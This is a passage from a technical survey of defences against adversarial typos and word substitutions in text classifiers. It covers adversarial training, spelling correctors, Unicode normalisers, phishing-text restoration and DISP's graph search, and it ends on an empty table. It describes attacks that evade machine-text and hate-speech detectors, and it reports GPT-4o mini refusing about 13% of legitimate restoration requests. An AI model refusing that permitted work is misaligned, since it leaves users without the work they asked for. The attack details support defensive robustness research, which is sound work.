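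Training against one level of attack did not protect against the other. Training with Charmer did not change the success rate of the word-level attack. Training with TextGrad restored 21% of the accuracy lost to word-level attack but lowered accuracy under character-level attack from 33% to 26%. Most of that drop comes from lower clean accuracy, since the character-level attack's success rate rose only from 64% to 67%, which is within the variation between runs. During TextGrad training, clean accuracy and accuracy under character-level attack improved for about the first 400 steps and then declined.

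The separation makes sense because a substituted word usually reaches the model as familiar tokens with a somewhat different meaning, while a misspelled word arrives as unusual fragments. Learning to treat "film" like "movie" gives a model no practice with "mvoie". TextGrad also changed the meaning of more than half the sentences it altered, by its developers' own count. In those cases, TRADES pushes the model to give the same answer to two sentences with different meanings, which may explain why clean accuracy fell by 11.5 points.

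The published results for these trained models cover only one character-level attack, limited to a single edit, and TextFooler. It is therefore unknown how much of the 69.5% would remain after a second edit. Abad Rocamora and colleagues nevertheless consider adversarial training more promising than spelling correctors, which Charmer also defeats.

### Training on shifted embeddings

A cheaper approach leaves the text alone and alters the embeddings, which are numbers and so do allow small changes. Let *X* be the embeddings of a text's tokens and δ a set of small shifts, one for each number in *X*. With *f* now standing for the part of the model after the embedding table, the objective becomes

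minimise over θ: average over (*x*, *y*) of [ max over δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of *L*(*f*(*X* + δ; θ), *y*) ]

Here ‖δ‖ is the size of the shift, the square root of the sum of its squared entries, and ε is the largest size allowed. The search is the same as for images. If *g* is the gradient of the loss with respect to δ, each step replaces δ with δ + α*g*/‖*g*‖, where α is the step size, and scales the result back if its size exceeds ε. FreeLB, a 2020 method, trains language models this way with a small ε.

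Li, Xu and colleagues (2021), in *Searching for an Effective Defender*, found that the limit was too tight. Their variant, FreeLB++, removes it and takes more steps. The number of steps now determines how far the search can reach, because the shift after *t* steps is at most *t*α. Removing the limit raised BERT's accuracy on AG-News under TextFooler from 30.5% to 45.8%, and with 30 steps it reached 51.5%. Beyond 30 steps, accuracy under attack fell again, which Li and colleagues suggest happened because the shifted embeddings no longer resembled the original text.

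They compared FreeLB++ with ten other defences in a benchmark of word substitution. To keep the altered texts readable, they let attackers replace at most 30% of the words in AG-News and 10% in IMDb. They also limited the number of queries. BERT-Attack, one of the attacks in the table, uses BERT itself to suggest replacement words. "Augmentation" means adding examples generated beforehand by an attack to the training data. The figures are accuracies in percent.

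| Training | AG-News, clean | AG-News, TextFooler | AG-News, BERT-Attack | IMDb, clean | IMDb, TextFooler | IMDb, BERT-Attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 94.5 | 19.1 | 27.2 | 92.1 | 10.3 | 5.8 |
| Augmentation | 94.4 | 38.6 | 42.9 | 91.9 | 19.0 | 7.4 |
| FreeLB | 94.7 | 31.6 | 43.9 | 93.0 | 29.4 | 21.7 |
| FreeLB++ | 95.1 | 51.5 | 41.8 | 93.2 | 45.3 | 39.9 |

FreeLB++ restored 43% of the accuracy lost to TextFooler on both IMDb and AG-News, and slightly raised clean accuracy. Against BERT-Attack it restored 40% on IMDb but only 22% on AG-News, where plain augmentation did a little better. FreeLB++ needs no synonym list and no knowledge of the attack, so its results are more impressive than those of defences that train on the attacker's own word list.

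The benchmark offers no evidence about misspellings, though. Li and colleagues used DeepWordBug, a character-level attack, when choosing limits for the attackers, but left it out of the comparison of defences. The original TextBugger attack can misspell words, but the benchmark's version replaced them with synonyms.

### Character edits outside the trained region

Cohen and colleagues' findings suggest that this method will work less well against misspellings. They plotted the embeddings of clean sentences and their edited versions. Most sentences with word-level edits fell within the region that embedding-space training covers, but many with character-level edits fell outside it. Changing only a letter's case often leaves the token whole and the embedding close to the original, while an edit that splits a token can move the embedding far away.

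Their experiments support the same conclusion as the two-dimensional plot, which is only a crude guide to distances in a space with hundreds of dimensions. Their basic method, SDBN, shifts every number in the embeddings in a single step, up or down by ε = 0.0001, whichever raises the loss. They tested it on BLESS, a task about the relation between two words, with the language model DeBERTa-v3. They trained the model with 1,000 clean training examples and LoRA, which trains a small set of added parameters and leaves the original ones unchanged.

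| Training | Clean accuracy (%) | Deleted letter (%) | Swapped letters (%) | Doubled letter (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 89.81 | 60.67 | 56.82 | 68.51 |
| SDBN | 89.83 | 60.84 | 57.22 | 68.66 |
| SDBN-h | 89.61 | 65.14 | 62.80 | 72.54 |

SDBN restored about 1% of the accuracy lost to each kind of typo. Simply enlarging the region does not solve the problem for this one-step method. On Banking77, a collection of bank customers' questions, SDBN's clean accuracy fell from 72.9% with ε at 0.0001 to 63.0% at 0.001 and 4.4% at 0.01.

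SDBN-h, the hybrid version, adds a search over real misspellings. For part of each training batch, the program picks one type of edit at random, such as deletion, swapping or a look-alike Cyrillic letter, and applies it at every position in the text. This yields a list of candidates *z*. With *E*(*x*) for the embeddings of text *x* and *g* for the gradient of the loss at those embeddings, it scores each candidate by

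⟨*g*, *E*(*z*) − *E*(*x*)⟩

The angle brackets mean multiplying matching entries and adding up the products. The score estimates how much the edit would raise the loss, and the model trains on the candidate with the highest score. The same gradient is used to score every candidate, which limits the extra computation. A training step took 116 milliseconds with standard LoRA, 163 with SDBN and 171 with SDBN-h.

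SDBN-h restored between 15% and 19% of the lost accuracy while barely lowering accuracy on clean text. That is far less than the 61% in the Charmer experiment, even though the test typos were random and of kinds included in training. The gap may partly reflect the different tasks and models and the small training set of 1,000 examples, but the selection rule is also questionable. Its score is accurate only for small shifts in the embeddings, while the method is meant for edits that cause large ones. When an edit changes the number of tokens, *E*(*z*) − *E*(*x*) also depends on how the program aligns the two sequences.

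Cohen and colleagues' third version, SDBN-p, is for models that generate text and does not use this estimate. GPT-5.2 first writes several versions of each training example, with typos and rephrasings. The program then computes the actual loss on each and trains the model on the version with the highest loss. After training on 200 examples from the question-answering dataset SQuAD, Qwen-2.5-7B gave exactly the right answer to 69.0% of questions with keyboard typos, up from 47.4%. Its score on clean questions also rose, from 58.0% to 72.8%, so most of the improvement was a general gain from the additional training text. The gap between clean questions and those with typos shrank from 10.6 points to 3.8.

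### A robust text encoder for CLIP

Charmer's main drawback for training is that it is slow. In *Robustness in Both Domains*, Abad Rocamora, Schlarmann and colleagues (2025) developed a faster search and applied it to CLIP, a pair of models that turn images and captions into embeddings in a shared space. Image search and image generators rely on CLIP's text encoder, so a misspelling that shifts a caption's embedding can affect both.

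Their method, LEAF, needs no labels. Let *f*₀ be the original text encoder, which stays fixed, and *f*(·; θ) the copy in training. The objective is

minimise over θ: sum over captions *x* of [ max over *x′* in *B*(*x*) of ‖*f*₀(*x*) − *f*(*x′*; θ)‖² ]

The new encoder thus learns to give a misspelled caption the embedding that the old one gave to the correct caption. Other software built on CLIP can use the new encoder without retraining. To find *x′*, the program tries a space at 50 random positions, keeps the most damaging position, and tries 50 random characters there. The number of attempts doesn't depend on the caption's length, so the program can process a whole batch at once. In a trial on a small CLIP model, attacking 128 sentences took 3.2 seconds with this method and 118 with Charmer. Accuracy under attack after training was almost the same, at 59.8% and 60.2% respectively.

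Abad Rocamora and colleagues then trained larger encoders on 80,000 captions for 30 passes, allowing one edit per caption. They tested these encoders on AG-News, without any training on news, by comparing the embedding of each item with the embedding of each category. They used Charmer as the attack, limited to one edit. The figures below are for versions with the original image encoder.

| CLIP model | Clean, before (%) | Clean, after (%) | Attacked, before (%) | Attacked, after (%) | Restored share |
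|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-L/14 | 74.4 | 73.9 | 44.7 | 60.1 | 52% |
| ViT-H/14 | 71.1 | 71.1 | 37.6 | 50.2 | 38% |
| ViT-g/14 | 67.3 | 67.3 | 35.8 | 47.4 | 37% |

Unlike BERT in the Charmer experiment, these models lost almost no clean accuracy on text. But in image classification, where the model compares each image with a short caption for every label, ViT-L/14's accuracy fell from 76.4% to 73.4%.

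This loss of accuracy would have been much larger without a rule that training edits must not create new English words. Without the rule, one version's accuracy on images dropped from 74.7% to 65.5%. A plausible reason is that an edit can turn "a photo of a cat" into "a photo of a car", and an encoder that learns to embed both alike can no longer distinguish them.

Random edits alone helped more here than in the BERT experiments. With one random edit per caption and no search, ViT-L/14 gained 9.9 points under attack, compared with 18.7 points with the full search. Two differences probably helped. LEAF trains the encoder to match the full embedding of the correct caption, which gives more detailed feedback than the sentence labels that Pruthi and colleagues used. It also makes 30 passes over 80,000 captions, which supply up to 2.4 million misspelled examples.

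In the CLIP experiments, training on single edits also helped against larger budgets. On AG-News, the undefended encoder's accuracy was close to zero with four or more edits, while the encoder trained on single edits was more accurate at every budget from one to five. In an image search test, the undefended ViT-L/14 ranked the right image first for 49.1% of unedited captions, 37.3% after one edit and 30.7% after two. The robust version scored 48.7%, 45.1% and 40.2%, recovering 66% of the loss from one edit and 52% from two. Abad Rocamora and colleagues did not test word-level attacks, arguing that these often change the meaning.

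### Training a detector together with its attacker

Attackers can evade detectors of machine-written text by editing a language model's output until it passes as human. In *Iron Sharpens Iron*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025) present GREATER, a system that trains a detector and an attacker together. The detector is based on the language model XLM-RoBERTa.

The attacker changes tokens rather than individual letters. A small network estimates which tokens most affect the detector's prediction. The attacker shifts the embeddings of those tokens in the direction that most changes a stand-in model's prediction, then converts the results back into real tokens. It substitutes these into the text one at a time until the detector labels the text human, then undoes every unnecessary substitution. In each training step, the attacker updates first and produces new examples. The detector then trains on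 both the original and the altered texts, and the altered texts become harder to classify as the attacker improves.

| Attack on the detector | Success before (%) | Success after (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Mixture of small edits | 34.65 | 8.85 |
| Typos introduced during generation | 60.10 | 1.08 |
| TextFooler | 72.29 | 6.11 |
| GREATER's own attacker | 96.58 | 46.08 |

In this experiment, unlike the BERT one, training on token substitutions did seem to protect against typos. But a fixed procedure produced the typos without searching for edits that fool the detector, and all six attacks that did search replaced words or tokens. How the detector would fare against a program such as Charmer is therefore unknown. An ordinary augmentation method that trained on edited text did better against the mixture of small edits, which succeeded 4.58% of the time, but it gave no protection against typos introduced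 during generation, which succeeded 61.57% of the time.

Attack success rates on machine-written text also do not measure how often a detector mislabels human writing. A detector that labelled every text machine-written would bring all these rates to zero while misclassifying every human-written text. The rates need to be read alongside the detector's false positive rate.

The attacker used in training still succeeded on 46% of texts. Training against a stronger attacker helps. When Li and colleagues raised the number of queries the attacker could make, the success rate of a separate paraphrasing attack fell from 10.8% to 3.5%. Each additional query adds to the computation needed for training, which they already describe as substantial.

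## Correcting the spelling before the classifier reads the text

A spelling corrector changes the text without changing the classifier, so one corrector can serve many classifiers. Training it requires no labelled examples, because a program can misspell any correct text and use the original as the answer.

### A recogniser that ignores the order of inner letters

Many spelling checkers look for the dictionary word at the smallest edit distance, which works badly on long, heavily garbled words. *Robsut Wrod Reocginiton via Semi-Character Recurrent Neural Network* (Sakaguchi, Duh and colleagues, 2016) instead draws on people's ability to read words with jumbled inner letters. Its network represents each word by three lists of numbers: one for the first letter, one for the last, and one that counts each letter in between, regardless of order. For "University", the lists record a U, a y, and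 then two i's and one each of e, n, r, s, t and v.

The network takes the words of a sentence in turn and keeps a running summary of what it has processed. Let *h* be this summary at a given word, and *w*ᵥ a learned vector for the vocabulary word *v*. The probability that *v* is the intended word is then

exp(*w*ᵥ · *h*) / (sum of exp(*w*ᵤ · *h*) over all vocabulary words *u*)

The most probable word becomes the correction. Since *h* also depends on the neighbouring words, context can help to decide between similar candidates.

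The effect of each kind of edit shows up in the input for "beautiful":

| Edit | Spelling | First letter | Inner letters | Last letter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | beautiful | b | a e f i t u u | l |
| Swap | beuatiful | b | a e f i t u u | l |
| Insertion | beauxtiful | b | a e f i t u u x | l |
| Deletion | beatiful | b | a e f i t u | l |
| Keyboard substitution | beautigul | b | a e g i t u u | l |

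The swap leaves the input unchanged, so the network gives the same output as for the correct spelling. Each of the other edits changes a count, and the network can correct it only if it has learned from examples that the altered set of letters still most likely means "beautiful".

Sakaguchi and colleagues misspelled every word of four or more letters in a collection of newspaper text. The network recovered 99.0% of words with jumbled inner letters, 96.7% of words with an inserted letter and 85.7% of words with a deleted one. Enchant, a widely used spelling checker, recovered 57.2%, 88.5% and 37.0%. Deletions are hardest because they destroy information. For example, "mss" could be "mess", "mass" or "miss". A version of the network with only 50 units in its hidden layer took up just 2 megabytes and still recovered 98.5% of the jumbled words.

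Ignoring the order of inner letters makes some different words identical, such as "form" and "from" or "there" and "three". Sperduti and Moreo (2025), in *Typoglycemia under the Hood*, counted these collisions in the British National Corpus, a sample of roughly 100 million words of English. Only 1,372 of its 1.09 million distinct words collide with another, about one in 800, but some of them are very common, and together they occur around 2.5 million times. BERT could pick the right candidate from the context in 96.6% of the sentences containing such a word. However, that context was spelled correctly, and an attacker could misspell it too.

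### Three ways to handle an unknown word

The recogniser can output only words from its vocabulary or "unknown". Pruthi and colleagues point out that the 2016 tests counted only words inside the vocabulary, so a recogniser could have scored 100% by learning only a handful of words. Rare words matter more when there is an attacker, who can target them. In the film reviews that Pruthi and colleagues used, 5.25% of the test words had never occurred in training.

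They trained a recogniser with a vocabulary of 10,000 words on misspelled reviews, and compared three responses to the output "unknown":

- Pass-through hands the original string, misspelled or not, to the classifier.
- The neutral response replaces the word with "a", which is about equally common in favourable and hostile reviews.
- The background response asks a second recogniser, trained on 54,000 longer reviews from IMDb with a vocabulary of 78,470 words.

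The second recogniser made more errors alone than the two did together (8.7% against 6.9%), partly because it has so many words to choose from. It therefore handles only the words the first one cannot identify.

The table shows word error rate and BERT's accuracy on SST-2, both as percentages. Word error rate is the share of words that the corrector got wrong when every eligible word had one edit. After the Deadline is a free spelling corrector that uses context. The attacker searched for edits against the corrector and classifier together.

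| Corrector | Word error rate | Clean accuracy | One edit | Two edits | Restored share, one edit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 90.3 | 45.8 | 24.6 | – |
| After the Deadline | 11.2 | 89.0 | 67.0 | 55.0 | 48 |
| Pass-through | 10.2 | 89.8 | 68.0 | 58.5 | 50 |
| Background | 6.9 | 89.3 | 73.0 | 67.5 | 61 |
| Neutral | 10.6 | 88.3 | 75.0 | 68.0 | 66 |

Even the weakest of these correctors restored far more than the 3% that retraining on failures achieved in the same experiment. The neutral version kept BERT at its clean accuracy of 88.3% after one or two swaps, as the design of the input guarantees. Insertions were the most damaging single type of attack and reduced BERT's accuracy to 78.0%.

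These results hold for an attacker who changes one or two inner letters per sentence. When the attacker could make one edit in every word, Jones and colleagues found that BERT was only 35.3% accurate with a recogniser of this kind correcting its input.

### Why the less accurate corrector protected better

The background version of the spelling corrector made a third fewer word errors than the neutral version, but BERT was two points less accurate with it under a one-edit attack. That difference could be chance, and it was only half a point under two edits. However, all three BiLSTM classifiers that Pruthi and colleagues tested were also more accurate with the neutral version, by 1.6 to 3.6 points under one edit.

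Their explanation is that an attacker needs a choice of harmful inputs, and some correctors offer more choice than others. They call this property sensitivity. Let *s′*₁, …, *s′*ₙ be all the versions of a sentence *s* that one type of attack can produce. Let *W* be the corrector and *V* the step that converts its output into the classifier's input, such as a list of token IDs. Then

sensitivity = average over *s* of [ number of different values among *V*(*W*(*s′*₁)), …, *V*(*W*(*s′*ₙ)) ] / *n*

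The word "charming" has five possible inner swaps. If it is in the recogniser's vocabulary, all five lead to the same output, and the sensitivity is 1/5, or 20%. If the recogniser instead returns "unknown", the neutral response turns all five into "a", which again gives 20%. Pass-through sends BERT five different strings with different word pieces, so the sensitivity is 5/5, or 100%. Under pass-through, a classifier that takes only whole words would give all five the same "unknown" token, so the sensitivity would stay at 20%.

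A second example shows how a corrector can make fewer errors than another and still help the attacker more. Suppose a word has ten possible misspellings. Corrector A restores seven of them and turns the other three into three different wrong words, for an error rate of 30% and a sensitivity of 4/10. Corrector B restores only six and turns the other four into "a", for an error rate of 40% and a sensitivity of 2/10. Against A, the attacker can try three wrong words, one of which may well change the sentiment of the review, whereas against B the attacker can only delete the word.

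The measurements fit this account. For classifiers that use characters or word pieces, sensitivity under edits of any type was 30.3% with pass-through, 14.7% with the background recogniser and 11.3% with the neutral word. BERT's accuracy under attack rose in the same order. For the word-only classifier, pass-through had a lower sensitivity than the background recogniser (11.3% against 13.1%) and protected better (63.2% against 59.6%), although it made more word errors.

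Sensitivity is a limited measure. It can never fall below 1/*n*, so the figures for different types of edit are not comparable. The neutral version scored 17.5% on swaps and 0.8% on insertions, although insertions did far more harm. Sensitivity also counts different inputs without regard to how damaging each one is. A corrector that replaced every word with "a" would have the lowest possible sensitivity and be useless. Pruthi and colleagues consider sensitivity the more important of the two factors for their correctors, whose error rates were all fairly low. That is a plausible reading of the data, but it is not yet a general rule because they compared only three closely related versions.

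### The cost of changing words that were right

Overcorrection means changing a word that was already correct. On SST-2 it was mild, lowering BERT's clean accuracy by two points with the neutral response. A film review usually contains several words that indicate its sentiment, so losing one rare word seldom matters.

Errors in single words matter more in paraphrase detection. The classifier must decide whether two sentences have the same meaning, and the answer can depend on one name. Pruthi and colleagues retrained the recogniser on news sentences for this task and tested it on 200 examples.

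| Corrector | Clean accuracy (%) | One edit (%) | Two edits (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 89.0 | 60.0 | 31.0 |
| After the Deadline | 89.9 | 75.8 | 61.6 |
| Pass-through | 89.0 | 84.5 | 81.5 |
| Neutral | 84.0 | 82.5 | 82.5 |

The neutral version lost five points on clean text because it altered correctly spelled names. Pass-through left unknown names intact, lost nothing on clean text and was ahead under one edit. The neutral version's lead under two edits was two examples out of 200. Pass-through is the better choice for this task, so the best response to an unknown word depends on how much the classifier relies on rare words.

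A larger vocabulary reduces the number of unknown words but can introduce other errors. *TextShelter* (2025) extends the recogniser by also training it on edits to outer letters. Its developers tried vocabularies of 5,000 to 50,000 words, and results levelled off at around 20,000. They warn that with a larger vocabulary, the corrector may turn misspellings into rare words that nobody intended. Their original word list also treated the "'ve" in "I've" as a separate word, which the corrector sometimes changed to "live". They fixed this by storing each contraction as one entry.

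Context makes a large difference to these choices. The extended recogniser adds ELMo embeddings, word vectors computed from the whole sentence. In a static test, removing them lowered accuracy on attacked SST-2 reviews by about ten points.

### Undoing character tricks with fixed rules

Some changes need no trained model to reverse. Examples are look-alike letters from another alphabet and zero-width characters, which are invisible on the screen but change the tokens. Bitton, Pavlova and Evtimov (2022), in *Adversarial Text Normalization*, built a clean-up program for such cases, the Adversarial Text Normalizer. It has three groups of rules:

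1. To undo inserted characters, it counts the punctuation marks inside each word. If there are more than a set number, and the word is not a web address, it removes them and joins the letters back together.
2. To undo look-alikes, it uses a table that maps each unusual character to the matching one on a keyboard.
3. To undo self-censorship such as "k!ll", it compares the string with a list of abusive and violent words. The first letter, the last letter and the length must all match, while punctuation may replace any of the letters in between.

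The program handled about 77 texts per second on an ordinary server processor. An engineer can add a rule for a new trick without retraining the classifier.

Bitton and colleagues tested this defence with five hate-speech classifiers that other researchers had trained on difficult examples written by people. The altered texts came from AugLy, a software library that applies random edits. The figures below are averages over the five classifiers, whose average score on unaltered text was 74.1%.

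| Change to the text | Score without clean-up (%) | Score with clean-up (%) | Restored share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-width characters | 46.5 | 74.3 | 101% |
| Decorative Unicode fonts | 49.9 | 73.6 | 98% |
| Unicode look-alikes | 55.5 | 73.5 | 97% |
| Inserted punctuation | 48.5 | 57.9 | 37% |
| Inserted spaces | 48.3 | 51.7 | 13% |
| Keyboard look-alikes, such as "@" for "a" | 53.9 | 54.2 | 2% |
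| Typos | 59.6 | 59.6 | 0% |

On unaltered text, the program changed the average score by only 0.1 points. Results were similar for natural language inference, where a model decides whether one text supports or contradicts another. Across five models, zero-width characters cut average accuracy from 60.6% to 38.3%, and the clean-up brought it back to 60.5%. The clean-up did not help with typos, where accuracy was 45.4% without it and 45.3% with it.

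The table separates changes with only one possible origin from the rest. A Cyrillic "а" has no legitimate reason to appear in the middle of an English word, so a rule can safely replace it. But "7" is a normal character, and a rule that changed every "7" to "t" would corrupt prices and dates. Correcting typos requires knowledge of words, which Bitton and colleagues left out to keep the program fast.

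An attacker who knows the rules can use changes they do not cover. Bitton and colleagues asked members of a cybersecurity team to write altered hate speech, first from experience and then with the program's code in front of them. On these 98 texts, the clean-up raised the average score only from 39.5% to 41.3%. Many of the texts contained typos or keyboard look-alikes.

A longer list of look-alike characters does not always help. *Attacking Only Half the Data* (2026) applied similar clean-up steps before nine detectors of machine-written text. Zero-width characters had caused one detector to label 98.5% of human-written texts as machine-written, and cleaning reduced that to 1.0%. A hand-picked table of look-alikes removed 61.8% of the substituted characters, while the full list published by the Unicode standard removed 98.0% but still failed to restore detection. The full list also overcorrected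 individual characters in clean human text, which led four of the nine detectors to wrongly label more of it as machine-written. The hand-picked table did not increase these errors for any detector.

### Restoring real phishing messages

Most tests of recovery use text that researchers altered themselves. In *BitAbuse*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2025) collected real attacks from a website where people reported bitcoin fraud between 2017 and 2022. They found 26,591 sentences with visually altered characters in the reported emails and worked out the intended wording by hand. For comparison, they took 298,989 unaltered sentences from the same source and replaced characters at random with a probability of 20%.

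They then compared five ways of restoring the text by the share of words each method got right in the right position. Character BERT here is a version of BERT that processes single characters. Lee and colleagues trained it on pairs of altered and restored sentences.

| Method | Real attacks (%) | Random changes (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Table of look-alikes | 55.2 | 33.7 |
| Optical character recognition | 65.3 | 31.8 |
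| Spelling checker | 89.1 | 71.3 |
| GPT-4o mini | 71.7 | 50.3 |
| Character BERT | 99.8 | 95.3 |

The table of look-alikes failed partly because it lacked many of the symbols. It also can assign only one letter to each symbol, but the scammers used some symbols for several letters. The Greek "α", for example, stood for a, o, u, d, g or q, and the intended letter can be identified only from the letters around it.

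GPT-4o mini's low score is partly due to the measure, which compares words by position. If the model drops or adds a word, every later word is in the wrong position. On a measure that ignores position, the model reached 89.7% on the real attacks. It also refused about 13% of the requests because of their offensive or criminal content, which is a practical problem for a filter meant to process such messages.

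Character BERT made most of its mistakes where several altered characters stood next to each other. It restored one version of "address" as "uddress" and one version of "service" as "senside". Some errors were real words, such as "become" for "became".

The score of 99.8% probably overstates how well the method would work on a new campaign. When Lee and colleagues trained it on 1% of the real sentences, about 270 of them, it still restored 97.0% of the words in the test set. With 1% of the randomly altered sentences, it restored only 53.2%. The likely reason is that scammers reuse the same wording and symbols, so the real training and test sentences are very similar. Lee and colleagues also did not measure whether a phishing filter classified the restored text correctly. The comparison of the neutral and background responses showed that accurate restoration and correct classification do not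 always occur together.

### When the altered word is a real word

Correctors have the least evidence of an attack when it produces a valid word. Deleting the "l" from "place", for example, gives "pace", which is in every dictionary. A corrector that uses context can still detect that "at the right pace" is odd in a sentence about the position of a letter. Word-level attacks remove that clue by choosing replacements that fit the sentence. A corrector that changed such words would also have to change many unaltered ones. In the *TextShelter* experiments, the recogniser by Pruthi and colleagues did well against character-level attacks but was the weakest defence tested against word-level ones.

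The problem persists with current language models. In *Lexical Perturbations Disrupt LLM Reasoning*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) put random typos in a tenth of the words in questions given to several models. With keyboard typos, GPT-5.4's average accuracy on four tests fell from 90.8% to 81.5%. In a separate experiment, they ran a spelling checker before the model Llama-3.1-8B on 100 reading comprehension questions and 100 school mathematics questions. With keyboard typos, the model got three more reading questions and two more mathematics questions right. With swapped letters, it got one fewer reading question and four fewer mathematics questions right. These changes are too small to show whether the checker helps or harms.

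Zhu and colleagues also built a more careful corrector, which flags suspicious words and then looks for a close match in the vocabulary. It restored the original word 67% to 70% of the time, with a false-repair rate of 22% to 25%. Accuracy did not rise significantly for any of four models on either test. When the researchers supplied the correct tokens themselves, accuracy returned to its original level, so the models could answer the questions and the corrector was at fault. They suggest that a wrong but fluent word is worse than a misspelled one because it changes the question without the odd fragments that would signal an error.

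Typos in numbers are especially hard to correct. If a typo turns "48" into "84", the result is just as valid, so a dictionary is no help, and the right figure can rarely be inferred from the rest of the question. Among mathematics questions that the models had answered correctly, swapped characters led to a wrong answer 77% of the time when they affected a number and 33% otherwise.

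## Finding altered words and replacing them by graph search

An attacker who changes "best" to "bets" leaves a valid word, so only the rest of the sentence shows that something is wrong. *Learning to Discriminate Perturbations for Blocking Adversarial Attacks in Text Classification* (Zhou, Jiang and colleagues, 2019) presents DISP, a system that uses this context to decide which words have been altered, then searches a graph for replacements for those words only. It is meant to work against both character-level and word-level attacks. Like a spelling corrector, DISP changes the text without changing the classifier.

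### From a flagged word to a replacement

DISP repairs a text in three steps:

1. A copy of BERT, called the discriminator, processes the whole text and flags every word that it classifies as altered.
2. For each flagged word, a second copy of BERT, the embedding estimator, takes the two words on either side and predicts the embedding of the word that belongs between them.
3. A graph search finds a word whose embedding is close to the prediction, and the program puts it in place of the flagged word.

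The discriminator turns the *i*-th word into a vector *T*ᵢ of 768 numbers, which also depends on the rest of the text. It then computes two scores,

*w*₀ · *T*ᵢ + *b*₀ for "unaltered" and *w*₁ · *T*ᵢ + *b*₁ for "altered",

and flags the word if the second is higher. The vectors *w* and the constants *b* come from training. Zhou and colleagues altered words in the training texts at random, with new character-level and word-level changes in each pass, and trained the discriminator to pick them out.

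The estimator receives five words, with the middle one replaced by a blank. It multiplies its vector for the blank by a learned 768 × 300 matrix to produce a predicted 300-dimensional embedding, *e*ᵢ. It trains by sliding a five-word window over ordinary sentences and blanking out the middle word, so it needs no attacked text. Training minimises the mean squared error between *e*ᵢ and the embedding of the missing word.

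A standard language model would instead assign a probability to every word in the vocabulary. Zhou and colleagues argue that this takes a lot of training data and is more precise than necessary. They assume that the classifier can choose the right label from a word with a similar meaning.

However, the blank hides useful spelling information. "Disapponitment" still contains every letter of "disappointment", but the estimator uses only the neighbouring words. Squared error makes the prediction even less specific, because the average embedding of all the words that might fit minimises that error. In "a ___ film", both "brilliant" and "dreadful" fit, so the prediction falls somewhere between their embeddings.

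### Looking up a word among two million

Zhou and colleagues took their embeddings from fastText, a public collection with vectors of 300 numbers for two million words. The simplest way to find the nearest word is to compare the prediction with every vector in the collection. With *n* words and *k* numbers per vector, that takes about *kn* operations, or 600 million here for each flagged word. In *Efficient and robust approximate nearest neighbor search using Hierarchical Navigable Small World graphs*, Malkov and Yashunin (2016) measured 95 milliseconds for one full comparison with a smaller collection of 1.2 million word vectors of 100 numbers each. DISP uses their faster, graph-based method.

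The method stores the words in a graph whose links join words with similar embeddings. The graph has several layers. The bottom layer contains every word, and each layer above contains a small random sample of the one below, so links in the upper layers span longer distances. To add a word *q*, the program does the following:

1. It draws a random number *u* between 0 and 1 and rounds −ln(*u*)/ln(*M*) down to a whole number *l*, which becomes the highest layer for *q*. *M* is the number of links a new word receives in each layer.
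2. It searches down from the top of the graph for the words nearest to *q*.
3. In layer *l* and every layer below it, it links *q* to up to *M* of these words. It considers the nearest first, and skips any candidate that is closer to a word already chosen than to *q*.
4. If a neighbour now has too many links, it trims them by the same rule.

The first step puts 1/*M* of the words in layer 1 or higher, 1/*M*² in layer 2 or higher, and so on. If *M* is 16 and there are two million words, layer 1 has about 125,000 words, layer 2 has 7,800, layer 3 has 490, layer 4 has 30 and layer 5 has two. The skipping rule in the third step spreads the links in different directions, which keeps separate clusters of words connected.

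A search starts from a fixed word in the top layer. The program moves to whichever neighbour of the current word is nearest the predicted embedding, and repeats until no neighbour is nearer than the current word. It then drops to the same word in the next layer down and continues. In the bottom layer it keeps a list of the best candidates instead of just one, which makes it less likely to get stuck at a word that is nearer than its neighbours when a still nearer word exists elsewhere. It stops when the nearest unexplored candidate is farther away than everything on the list.

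The number of layers grows with the logarithm of *n*. With *M* at 16, a dictionary 16 times as large needs one more layer. The average number of moves within a layer stays below a constant, however large *n* is. Each word in the layer has a fixed chance of also belonging to the layer above, and the path cannot pass through a word that does, because the search in the layer above would already have moved there. Long paths are therefore unlikely. Each move requires a limited number of comparisons of *k* numbers each, so a search takes a number of operations proportional to *k* log *n*. Building the graph takes *n* such searches, or about *kn* log *n* operations, but is done only once.

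This derivation assumes an ideal graph in which always moving to the nearest neighbour leads to the right word, which real graphs only approximate. Malkov and Yashunin confirmed the logarithmic growth by simulation for short vectors and left the question open for long ones. Indyk and Xu (2023), in *Worst-case Performance of Popular Approximate Nearest Neighbor Search Implementations*, later constructed data on which the search needs time proportional to *n* to be reasonably accurate. The *k* log *n* figure therefore describes typical behaviour and isn't guaranteed.

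The layers may also be unnecessary for vectors as long as DISP's. Lin and Zhao (2019), in *Graph based Nearest Neighbor Search*, found that the layers roughly doubled search speed for vectors of 4 numbers but made little difference at 32. Munyampirwa, Lakshman and Coleman (2024), in *Down with the Hierarchy*, compared the full graph with its bottom layer alone on 13 collections of up to 100 million vectors. The bottom layer was just as fast and used less memory. They suggest that a few heavily linked items, or hubs, already provide the shortcuts that the upper layers were meant to add.

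DISP searches the graph only after the discriminator has flagged a word, so the graph plays no part in detecting alterations. Its links connect words with similar meaning and usage, not similar spelling. Comparing against all two million words would take longer and return the same replacement, or occasionally a slightly better one. DISP's accuracy therefore depends on the discriminator and the estimator.

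### Results on short reviews

Zhou and colleagues tested three character-level and two word-level attacks. In "Old-form moviemaking at its best", the character-level attacks change "best" to "beast" by inserting a letter, "bet" by deleting one, or "bets" by swapping two. One word-level attack replaces "best" with a random word, such as "aggrandize", and the other uses one of the ten words with the nearest embeddings, such as "way".

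For each review and type of attack, a program generated 50 altered versions and ran undefended BERT on them. It kept one that changed BERT's answer or, if none did, the one that left BERT least confident. The experimenters then tested each defence on these same texts, so the test was static. In the example data published with DISP's code, *BERT Defender* by joey1993, the attack alters one word per text.

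Fifty random tries are a fairly weak attack. With one insertion, this attack left BERT at 65.0% accuracy on SST-2, whereas Pruthi and colleagues' exhaustive search lowered it to 46.2%. For swaps, the figures were much closer, at 67.7% and 64.1%. There are far more possible insertions than swaps, so 50 tries miss more of the harmful insertions.

The table gives percentage accuracy on SST-2. One retrained BERT learned from a fixed set of altered examples, and the other learned from new ones in every pass.

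| Defence | Clean | Insertion | Deletion | Swap | Random word | Similar word | Average attacked | Restored share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
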